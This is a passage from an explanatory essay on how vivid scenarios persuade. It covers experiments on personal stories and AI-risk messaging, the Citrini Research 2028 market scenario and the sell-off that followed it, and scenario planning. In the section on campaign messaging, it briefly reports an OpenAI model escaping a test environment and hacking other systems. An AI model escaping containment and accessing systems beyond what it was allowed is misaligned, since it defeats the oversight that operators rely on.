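| Policy support | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.36 standard deviations means that about 64% of the co-writers felt closer to the issue than the average reader of the expert's story. A lead of 0.16 means that about 56% were more supportive than the average reader, and a lead of 0.54 means that about 71% were.

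Subtracting one row from another gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert-written stories alone. Compared with people who had written about a celebrity, those who read the story of the girl with cancer felt closer to the issue of science funding by about 0.44 standard deviations, but they were no more supportive of it.

The closeness scores need careful interpretation because one question asked whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. The question about whether the level of funding felt relevant to their lives is a better test. None of the closeness questions asked how likely a satellite attack was. The co-writers may have come to think it more probable, as people did after imagining an election result, or less probable, as people did after struggling to imagine an illness.

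### Why closeness changed some opinions more than others

Ashkinaze and colleagues think participants had more settled opinions about science funding than about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Among people who had not co-written a story about the issue, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in support for science funding, but only 0.7% for satellite security. Participants who knew little about science funding increased their support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while support among better-informed participants hardly changed.

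The two experiments also measured support differently. The first used only two questions, and one of them asked how much American science had benefited the participant, which has little to do with policy. The second used seven, including one that asked whether participants would vote against a candidate who wanted to cut money for satellite security. Part of the difference between the topics may therefore come from the questions.

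Participants who felt closer to an issue also tended to support action on it, and in a statistical model of both experiments, closeness accounted for more than half of the personal story's advantage over the expert's. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned the stories, not closeness, and they measured closeness and support at the same time. Some participants might have described satellites as relevant because they had already decided that satellites deserved protection.

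A personal story can also distract from the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the substantive complaints came from co-writers who became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they thought less about national funding. Some people in the satellite experiment said their stories didn't cover how the attack had caused the disruption or how better security could have prevented it. These stories described daily life in detail but left out the part of the causal path that a voter needs to judge a policy.

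In both experiments, people were asked to imagine bad futures that didn't involve advanced AI. If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right about settled opinions, a personal story about AI should influence opinions on unfamiliar questions, such as whether outsiders should test a model before its release, more than on familiar ones, such as whether AI will take people's jobs. This is a guess based on two topics. The researchers also asked their questions right after the task, so it isn't known whether even the satellite effect lasted a week.

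### The 14-month wait

The same detail can make a story easier to picture but harder to believe, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call the specificity-credibility tradeoff. When they asked the co-writers in the science experiment what had worked and what hadn't, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme in both sets of answers. It helped some people picture the harm, but it gave others a specific claim to reject. One wrote that such a wait "across all places seemed unrealistic", especially for something as urgent as cancer. Others knew waits could be that long but didn't believe cuts to science funding would cause them.

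The first objection is to precision, and a vaguer phrase such as "a long wait" would have avoided it. The second is that the step from training grants to waiting lists is doubtful, which vaguer wording would not have changed. Explaining how many specialists the grants pay for might have answered the second objection, but it would also have added more claims for readers to dispute.

The system gave every participant the same 14-month wait and let them write the rest. A participant with a minor complaint could therefore find the wait absurd, while it might have been plausible for someone with a rare disease. The system could also get personal details wrong, as when it invented a telephone call to one participant's aunt, who had died.

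In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, at 29 of 78 substantive criticisms. People tended to object to the scale of the whole event, which one called "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet support rose most in this experiment. People can evidently find a story far-fetched and still change their minds, or at least a story can fail to convince some readers and persuade the rest. Ashkinaze and colleagues never varied the details, so the comparison doesn't show whether a more believable attack would have persuaded more people.

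In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments comparing vivid and dull versions of the same information, and found little evidence that the vivid versions were more persuasive. The main exception was that an account of one person often outweighed statistics about many. Later experiments by Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues suggest that vivid language helps when it illustrates the main argument and can hurt when it distracts from it. The 14-month wait is a borderline case, because it illustrates the harm very well but led some people to think about waiting lists instead of science.

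### Frightening texts about AI

Experiments on AI itself have mostly used articles and headlines instead of personal stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

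Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, although critics of such warnings had feared they would. Participants still judged present harms much more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it, so the capability ratings mix likelihood with capability. Someone could think AI capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting it to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

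Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested longer texts by giving 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence that tests could make AI safe. But it was unclear whether they had become more worried about people losing control of AI, which is one of the main ways a catastrophe might happen.

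Hou and colleagues analysed this packet only by comparing answers before and after. They asked the same question about society both times but different questions about safety tests, so some of the change in the safety-test answers could come from the questions themselves. In their main experiment, which did have comparison groups, they gave another 718 people neutral articles about AI that either included or left out phrases describing software as if it were human, such as "how they think". The phrasing made little or no difference to most opinions. Like Taylor and Thompson's review, this suggests that presenting the same content more vividly often has very little effect.

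Experts may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience of AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages to read. The first came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic race to superintelligence within a few years. The second was a summary of the risks by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about several dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

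Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but neither the overall change nor the differences between the passages were statistically significant. The vivid passage did not shift opinion more than the others. When Field asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Experts rated Russell's sober summary the most convincing of the four passages.

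These results leave open whether vivid scenarios influence experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small will usually miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, and would probably miss even one as large as the personal satellite story's 0.54 lead over the expert's in policy support. The passages differed in author, topic and argument as well as vividness. A better test would give half the experts Aschenbrenner's scenario and the other half a dry summary of the same claims.

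### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported change in judged likelihood comes from a public event with no comparison group. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The two men report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went ahead with it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

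Most people didn't change their answer, although the change in the median looks large. Each person chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares treated each range as its midpoint, so the median could only move in jumps. It moved by one range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

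The audience was also unusual, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the comparison. After hearing a speaker argue for a high number, people may feel some pressure to raise their earlier answer, even anonymously. And without a second audience that heard a different talk, we can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of simply thinking about the subject for an hour.

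The most informative result is the difference between newcomers and experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of message, which makes it more believable. A vivid scenario may have most of its effect the first time someone hears about the danger.

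### Asking people what would move them

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar result from Britain. In a randomised trial of 3,467 adults by the Social Change Lab, the extinction theme made people least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100.

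Trippenbach and colleagues, who work mostly for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, argue that people respond to what is concrete and immediate. Losing a job is more concrete than extinction, but it is also more familiar, seems more likely to most people, and is easier to connect with a political demand. One of the weakest messages was a very concrete one-sentence story, told in the first person, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. To find out whether concreteness matters, the researchers would have to compare a detailed extinction story with an abstract one, and a detailed story about unemployment with a statistic.

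When people choose the message they find most compelling, they are predicting how they would respond to it, and they can be wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial in which people said that gentle, polite messages about the climate would motivate them most. When Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues tried the messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones about local floods worked better. Messages about human extinction could also be more effective than people expect, although a flood in one's own street is much easier to picture.

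A campaign can avoid some of the credibility problem by starting with events that have already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports how focus groups of conservatives and liberals responded to messages about AI, recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turning to future catastrophe. Detail about a real incident makes a story more vivid without making it less probable, because the incident has already happened. The catastrophe at the end of the sequence is still just as uncertain. Focus groups are also too small, and depend too much on who happens to attend, to show that the sequence persuades the public.

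### Hopeful messages and frightening ones

People who call for more hopeful stories about AI often expect hope to motivate the public better than fear. The most direct test comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, which Johanna summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI. One dwelt on the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

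The frightening article raised judgements of risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, but the three did not differ significantly. Readers of the hopeful article thought that regulation would work better, and they rated their article as more credible than readers of the frightening one rated theirs. Each tone had only one article, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

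It is debatable whether calling for a pause is similar to calling for a regulator. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone convinced by a frightening story may want development to stop, but believing that rules can work is a reason to continue under them.

Research on other dangers suggests that frightening messages generally persuade people. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles on such messages, many of them about health. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. That advice is harder to give about superintelligence than about smoking, because a smoker can quit, while a reader who fears superintelligence can do little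 except join a campaign, vote or write to a politician.

Climate research is more mixed, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of action. In a 2024 experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues found that gloomy messages were the most effective at getting people to share information on social media, but people who read them did less of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports a later test of 17 approaches on 31,324 people in the United States, in which positive messages were the most effective at encouraging collective action. In the Facebook trial, urgent messages worked better. A frightening AI scenario might similarly spread widely without doing much to get people to take slower or duller action.

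### Hope that a danger can be avoided, and hope for a better world

Johanna's hopeful article was about preventing a catastrophe, not about a wonderful future with AI, so it can't show whether a detailed utopia would mobilise anyone. The best evidence on that question comes from Fernando and colleagues' 2018 experiments on ideal societies, which did not involve AI. Thinking about a utopia made people more critical of their own society and more willing to work for change. But in a survey from the same research, people who thought more about utopias were also more inclined to use them to escape from the present. A reader of a novel about a world without work might therefore join a movement, or might just enjoy the escape.

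The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has shown that the second reaction can be the stronger one. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 women in a weight-loss programme. After a year, the women who had expected to succeed had lost about 12 kilograms more than those who had not. But the women with the most positive daydreams about being slim had lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones. Oettingen and Doris Mayer later found that graduates who often fantasised about getting a good job sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers. These two studies only observed people, who may have daydreamed because they were already struggling. But in 2011 Heather Kappes and Oettingen assigned people to imagine an ideal future and found that they had less energy afterwards than people who imagined a less perfect one.

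Oettingen proposes that people who vividly imagine having reached a goal enjoy part of the reward early and relax. She recommends imagining the goal and then the obstacles in the way. But participants in Fernando and colleagues' research became more willing to act after imagining an ideal society, without needing to compare it with the present. One reason may be that people who picture a better society are constantly reminded that the real one is different, whereas someone picturing a new job can briefly forget not having one. Stating a willingness to work for change also takes far less effort than losing weight.

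Many hopeful AI futures seem to encourage the relaxed reaction. In Altman's sequence of dates and in Rudolf and Florence's list of benefits, companies and machines do nearly all the work, and the reader only has to wait. A vision that gives readers something to do, such as voting for a law that the story then shows in use, might have a different effect even with the same happy ending. Nobody appears to have tested this. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest trying their system on positive futures, and their design would suit such a test well. Some people would write about their own lives after AI had cured a disease, and others about their lives after it had failed badly, with equal detail and the same law at stake. Also asking how likely each future seemed would let the researchers measure all three effects at once.

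## When a hypothetical scenario is read as a forecast

People may treat a text as a forecast even when its author calls it a scenario. The label usually takes up a sentence or two at the start. If the rest of the text uses the past tense and gives dates and exact figures, it looks like a report, and headlines may omit the label. This happened in February 2026 to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay about AI and the American economy from the investment research firm Citrini Research. It appeared on a Sunday, and the next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points.

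### A memo from June 2028

James van Geelen, who runs Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote Citrini (2026), according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Near the top, they wrote in bold type, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." In the preface, they said they hoped readers would be better prepared for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely but very bad outcomes. A careful reader would therefore have known that the events were improbable as well as imaginary.

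Everything after the preface is a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, with the real date crossed out beside it. It opens with unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, down 38% from its October 2026 peak. The decimal place in the unemployment rate matches the format of official figures, though the story didn't need that precision. Citrini also wrote mock headlines in capital letters, attributed them to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, and made up a remark by Kevin Warsh as head of the central bank.

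The memo mixes true facts with invented ones. Private investors really did buy the software company Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, and in the memo Zendesk breaks the terms of its $5 billion loan in 2027. (Citrini slipped up with Discover, a credit card company whose shares fall by more than 10% in the memo's 2027. Capital One had bought it in May 2025, so it no longer had shares of its own.)

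At the end, Citrini reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of these events won't happen. But in the same paragraph, Citrini says it is certain that AI will keep improving faster and that human intelligence will lose some of its economic value. Even someone who read every word would therefore have found confident forecasts mixed in with the hypothetical scenario.

### From AI agents to unpaid mortgages

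The chain of events in Citrini's scenario begins with office software. A good programmer with an AI coding tool can copy the core of a commercial product in weeks, so companies threaten to build their own and win discounts from their suppliers. The suppliers cut staff and spend the savings on AI. ServiceNow, which charges for each user, also loses revenue when clients that lay off 15% of their workers cancel 15% of their licences.

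In the scenario, AI agents start to shop on people's behalf in 2027. An agent has no habits, so it compares twenty delivery services instead of opening DoorDash. It also avoids the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. Companies that profited from people's habits and impatience lose that income, and more office workers lose their jobs.

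These workers had been the economy's biggest spenders. Citrini writes that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending. In the memo, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. As people like her spend less, companies that sell to consumers weaken and buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs. Software companies then default on private loans that life insurers had helped fund, and by June 2028 it is unclear whether borrowers can keep paying $13 trillion in mortgages.

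Citrini argues that companies can spend more on AI even as their sales fall, so falling sales need not slow the whole process. In its example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million.

Figures like these also let readers check the story. In Citrini's memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. But by the memo's own figures, white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending, so if an average 2% of them stopped it completely, the total would fall by only 1.5%. To reach 3%, the people who lost their jobs would need to have spent twice as much as the average white-collar worker, or people who still had jobs would have to cut back out of fear. Both could happen, and the memo mentions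 the fear, but each is a further claim that a reader could easily miss.

### How the label came off

The day after Citrini published its scenario, Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) carried the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", although the article itself described a scenario. IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* mislabelled the scenario a prediction in its title. In March, the summary above Bordoloi's *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market* (2026) stated that the report "says AI will" eliminate white-collar jobs and crash markets by 38%.

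Other retellings were less clearly wrong. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, wrote that Citrini had "indicated" that AI could lead to 10% unemployment, and Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) described Citrini as "claiming" the same. "Could" is a fair way to describe a scenario, but "indicated" suggests a finding.

Summaries of a scenario are more likely to keep its figures than the assumptions behind them, because "unemployment of 10.2%" makes sense on its own, whereas the assumptions take pages to explain. Without those assumptions, the figure can be read as a forecast. The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused similar confusion. A summary can also identify a text as a scenario but misdescribe it in other ways. An introduction added to one republished copy of Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026)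 correctly calls the text "scenario-based" but describes it as the outlook of a "Global Investment Committee", which appears nowhere in the essay.

Many journalists described the essay accurately. Das (2026), in *Meet Alap Shah*, kept "scenario, not prediction" in the headline, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the essay a "self-published work of fiction". The careless articles also can't have caused much of Monday's fall, because Horner's appeared half an hour after the market closed and Bordoloi's three weeks later. People who sold shares during the day must mostly have been reacting to the essay itself, to messages and posts about it, or to something else.

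### Monday's losses

The S&P 500 fell 1% on Monday 23 February, to 6,837.75, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, fell 1.1%, and the Dow fell 1.7%. Some industries did much worse. The table combines index figures from TheStreet Pro, share prices from Barchart and the fall in IBM's share price from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

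| Company or index | Fall on Monday | Part in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.4% | None |
| Datadog (software) | More than 11% | None |
| Capital One | More than 8% | Loses card fees |
| American Express | More than 7% | Loses card fees and customers |
| DoorDash | More than 6% | Loses to cheaper rivals |
| Mastercard | More than 5% | Loses card fees |
| Dow Jones bank index | 4.26% | Card fees, mortgages |
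| Dow Jones software index | 3.93% | First industry to suffer |
| ServiceNow (software) | More than 3% | Main software example |

Another writer for TheStreet Pro called the essay the main reason for the selling, but noted that its authors had said it was not a prediction. Investors also had other news to react to. On Saturday, President Trump had said he would raise a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%, and the European Parliament then paused its approval of a trade deal. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press report that put the tariffs first and AI second. Anthropic had also promoted new features of its programming tool, Claude Code, which investors connected with COBOL, an old programming language still used in many banking systems on IBM's machines.

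### How much the essay can explain

Shares were already falling because of AI. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 lost 1.6% as investors sold companies that AI might harm, Fortune (2026) reported at the time. Citrini had described the same selling a day earlier, in a post about software companies: "The threat of a threat was enough to reprice them." A 1% fall on 23 February would not have been surprising even without the essay.

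The losses of individual companies are more informative. If the essay had driven the selling of software shares, the companies it named should have fallen further than similar ones it left out. But ServiceNow, its main example, fell much less than Datadog, which it never mentions. The Claude Code news also explains IBM's fall much better than the essay does. Banks could have fallen for either reason.

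The fall in payment and delivery companies' shares is the best evidence that the essay mattered, because neither tariffs nor COBOL gives investors much reason to sell DoorDash. The usual way to measure the effect of news on shares is an event study, which compares each share's movement with what would be expected given the rest of the market. A crude version, subtracting the market's 1% fall, leaves falls of roughly 6 percentage points for American Express, 5 for DoorDash and 4 for Mastercard. A proper study would also allow for how strongly each share usually moves with the market. Even then, it would still be hard to separate the essay's effect from that of the tariffs, because both became public while the market was closed for the weekend.

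The timing slightly weakens the case that the essay caused the sell-off. The essay had been online for about 19 hours when the market opened, but the S&P 500 started the day flat and even rose briefly, which surprised Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers. The heavy selling came later. Investors may have needed the morning to read 7,000 words, or they may have started selling when they saw how many people were talking about the essay.

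This evidence suggests that the essay caused a good part of the fall in payment and delivery shares, some of the fall in software and bank shares, and little of the fall in the market as a whole. The Financial Times, quoted in Fortune (2026), was also sceptical. It described a world where blog posts cause big moves in shares, "or at least where people think that they do", and wrote that the market was so expensive that a small trigger could make it fall.

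### Objections from economists

On Tuesday, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), whose title plays on Citrini's. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summed up his argument as a charge that the real crisis was ignorance of economics. Flight cited data showing that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He also argued that new technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and that the cost of computing power and electricity would hold AI back.

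The job advertisements are a weak objection, because most of the damage in the memo comes later, but they do count against its claim that a wave of AI layoffs had begun in early 2026. The objection about costs is stronger, because rising prices would limit Citrini's loop. If companies rushed to replace workers with AI, they would push up the price of computing power until some workers were cheaper again. Citrini assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper however much of it companies buy.

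The economist Paul Krugman thought the essay might be right about the disruption but was wrong about the recession. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he pointed out that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves other people with more to spend. In Citrini's example, half of the $30 million the company no longer pays in wages goes to AI suppliers, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the workers did and nobody invests the rest. Citrini would reply that the owners of AI companies are rich and save a lot. But in the memo, technology companies are still spending up to $200 billion a quarter on data centres.

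Krugman could see AI causing a recession only if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of this. The second half of the memo, about mortgages and private loans, is an attempt to describe that situation. The disagreement is therefore about the narrower questions of how much debt well-paid office workers and software companies carry, and how fast they would lose the income to pay it.

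### After the sell-off

Shah soon sounded more like a forecaster. In a television interview reported in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he proposed a tax on windfall gains from AI and sketched a scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. By the memo's figures, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs, so this would be about 2.5% of employment, a much smaller shock than 10.2% unemployment. But a listener would reasonably have taken it as something he thought might happen soon. The memo also includes a proposed tax on AI, so the essay resembled a plan in some ways from the start.

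Citrini kept using the original label. In an April post about a research trip to the Strait of Hormuz, the firm mentioned that its "hypothetical scenarios" had brought it death threats, though "only *semi*-credible ones". By then it had also recommended shares in companies that make optical parts for data centres. This is consistent with the memo, in which suppliers to the AI industry do well throughout.

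Good economic news in 2026 does little to refute the scenario, because in the memo productivity booms that year and the S&P 500 climbs to nearly 8,000 by October, about 17% above its close on the Monday after publication. The clearest tests come later. Citrini's scenario puts the economy in recession by the second quarter of 2027 and new claims for unemployment benefit at 487,000 in the third, and its headline figures are for June 2028.

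Gamblers have meanwhile turned the scenario into an explicit forecast. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, prediction markets will treat the scenario as having happened if the economy meets at least three of five conditions before July 2028. Two of these are unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. The conditions define what would make the forecast correct, which the essay never did. But a war or an ordinary banking crisis could also meet those two conditions, so the market's price is only an upper limit on the probability of Citrini's story.

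### Orson Welles and the Martians

Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938 as a series of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. In Krugman's telling, thousands of Americans panicked despite occasional reminders that it was a play. He thinks they were ready to panic because the Depression was dragging on and war was approaching in Europe. Investors in February 2026 were similarly anxious about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran.

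The panic was probably much smaller than is commonly believed. In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about six million people had heard the broadcast and that at least a million had been frightened or disturbed. But a ratings company had telephoned 5,000 homes on the evening of the broadcast, and only about 2% of those it reached were listening to Welles. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had exaggerated the panic, partly to discredit radio, which was taking their advertising. They also pointed out that being disturbed by a programme is not the same as panicking.

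This strengthens Krugman's comparison in one way, because in both cases the story that fiction had caused a panic was simpler and more entertaining than the truth, and so may have spread further than the evidence justified. But it also weakens the comparison, because nobody can say that the 1938 panic was real and exactly measured. The fall in share prices was both, and only its cause is in doubt.

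In one survey Cantril used, 63% of people who tuned in late took the play for news, compared with 20% of those who heard it from the beginning. Somebody who saw only a screenshot of Citrini's mock headlines was in a similar position to a listener who had missed the introduction. Unlike the radio audience, though, readers in February 2026 could tell from the essay's dates that unemployment of 10.2% in June 2028 was not current news. They could still think that a research firm expected it.

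### What the sellers believed

Investors may have sold because they mistook the scenario for a forecast. Or they may have understood that it was hypothetical and still learned of a danger they had neglected, as people do when a story suggests a cause they hadn't thought of. Krugman objects that the essay contained no new facts, but an argument can be new to someone who already knows the facts. Many investors knew about card fees and AI agents but hadn't connected the two.

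Investors may also have sold because they expected others to sell. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. An investor who thought the essay was nonsense could still have made money by selling DoorDash shares at ten in the morning and buying them back in the afternoon.

The fall could have been this large even if no one believed the story. Suppose that shares would be worth 38% less in Citrini's scenario than otherwise. Investors who raised its probability by just 2.6 percentage points should then pay about 1% less for shares (0.026 × 0.38 ≈ 0.01), which is about as much as the S&P 500 fell that day. Anyone who took the memo as an exact forecast had a reason to hold on to an index fund until October, when the market is near 8,000 in the scenario.

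Later prices would only partly help to tell the explanations apart. If payment shares recovered within days without good news to explain it, investors probably hadn't learned anything lasting, but they could have been either fooled or guessing what other investors would do. If the shares stayed down and analysts cut their forecasts of card fees in particular, it would be more likely that investors had learned something.

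A survey of the sellers that Monday would have given better evidence of what they thought. Researchers could have asked them what kind of text the essay was, how likely they thought such a crisis was before and after hearing of the essay, and how likely they thought other investors now considered it. Sellers who had been fooled would have called the essay a forecast. Those who had learned something would have called it a scenario, raised their own estimate and been able to name the step that was new to them. Those who were trying to anticipate other investors would have raised only their estimate of what others believed.

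## How detailed scenarios help and mislead planning

Citrini hoped its memo would leave readers better prepared for an unlikely crash, and planners usually write scenarios for the same reason. Some write several contrasting futures and look for a decision that would work acceptably well in all of them. Others write out step by step how a single plan would succeed, to find where it might fail. The detail in either exercise can expose a problem that a summary would hide, but it can also leave planners too sure that events will follow the story.

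### Several futures for one decision

Herman Kahn, who brought the word "scenario" into strategy, wrote out how nuclear wars might begin, spread and end, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he tabulated possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million deaths and one year of economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a century of recovery. The table appalled many readers. Shelters would be pointless if every nuclear war ended civilisation, but Kahn wanted to show that preparations could reduce the deaths and shorten the recovery.

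Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, began by separating what was already settled from what was still open. His example was the Ganges, where heavy rain in the upper valley means a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. By 1972 Wack's team thought a rise in the oil price was nearly as certain, because the exporting countries were gaining control of their oil and had little reason to keep increasing production. Most of Shell's managers still expected cheap oil. Wack showed them that their forecast depended on several extremely unlikely things happening at once, including huge new discoveries and exporters willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut supplies, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

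Planners who followed Wack usually work like this:

1. Choose a decision, and a date far enough ahead for its consequences to matter.
2. List the forces that will affect the result, and separate the nearly certain ones from those that could go either way.
3. Combine the most important uncertainties into a few futures that differ sharply.
4. Write the story of each future, checking that every event has a cause and that no two events contradict each other.
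5. Try each available choice in each future, and keep or adapt the choices that avoid disaster in all of them.
6. Decide which early signs would show that events are heading towards one of the futures, and watch for them.

The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning for AI, arguing that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods can predict the technology reliably, so a strategy shouldn't depend on one prediction. The Government Office for Science built its five AI scenarios from six uncertainties. Even if each uncertainty could go only two ways, there would be 64 combinations, so choosing five took a lot of judgement. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so policymakers can add a policy to each one and ask what would change.

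*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends having a computer generate thousands of scenarios and designing policies that would do well in almost all of them. This covers far more combinations, but the computer varies only what the modeller thought to include. If the modeller never considered an attack on ports, none of the scenarios would include one.

### Experts on Canada and Japan

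In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reported tests of how this kind of exercise affects experts' judgement. Some specialists considered whether Quebec would leave Canada, and others considered how Japan would fare. They judged a few broad outcomes and then a larger number of detailed scenarios. When they judged the scenarios one at a time, their probabilities added up to more than 100%, as support theory predicts.

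Suppose an expert gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. The expert then reads three stories in which Canada stays together, giving each a 30% chance, and four in which it breaks up, giving each 15%. These add up to 150%, and scaling them back to 100% leaves a 60% chance of staying together and a 40% chance of breaking up. The expert may have learned nothing about Canada, but the estimated chance of a break-up rose because more of the stories described one and each seemed too plausible to be given a very low probability.

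Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". Foxes were the better forecasters in his main study of 284 experts, but the scenario exercises, which were meant to open people's minds, inflated the probabilities foxes assigned more than those hedgehogs assigned. Foxes could see some merit in nearly every story, including those a hedgehog could reject for not fitting the big idea.

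Canada stayed together, so the forecasts of experts who came to expect a break-up became less accurate. But a single outcome is weak evidence that they were wrong to change their minds, especially since Quebec's voters rejected independence in October 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%. The totals above 100% are much better evidence of a mistake, because they could not have been correct whatever Quebec decided.

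### One scenario against several

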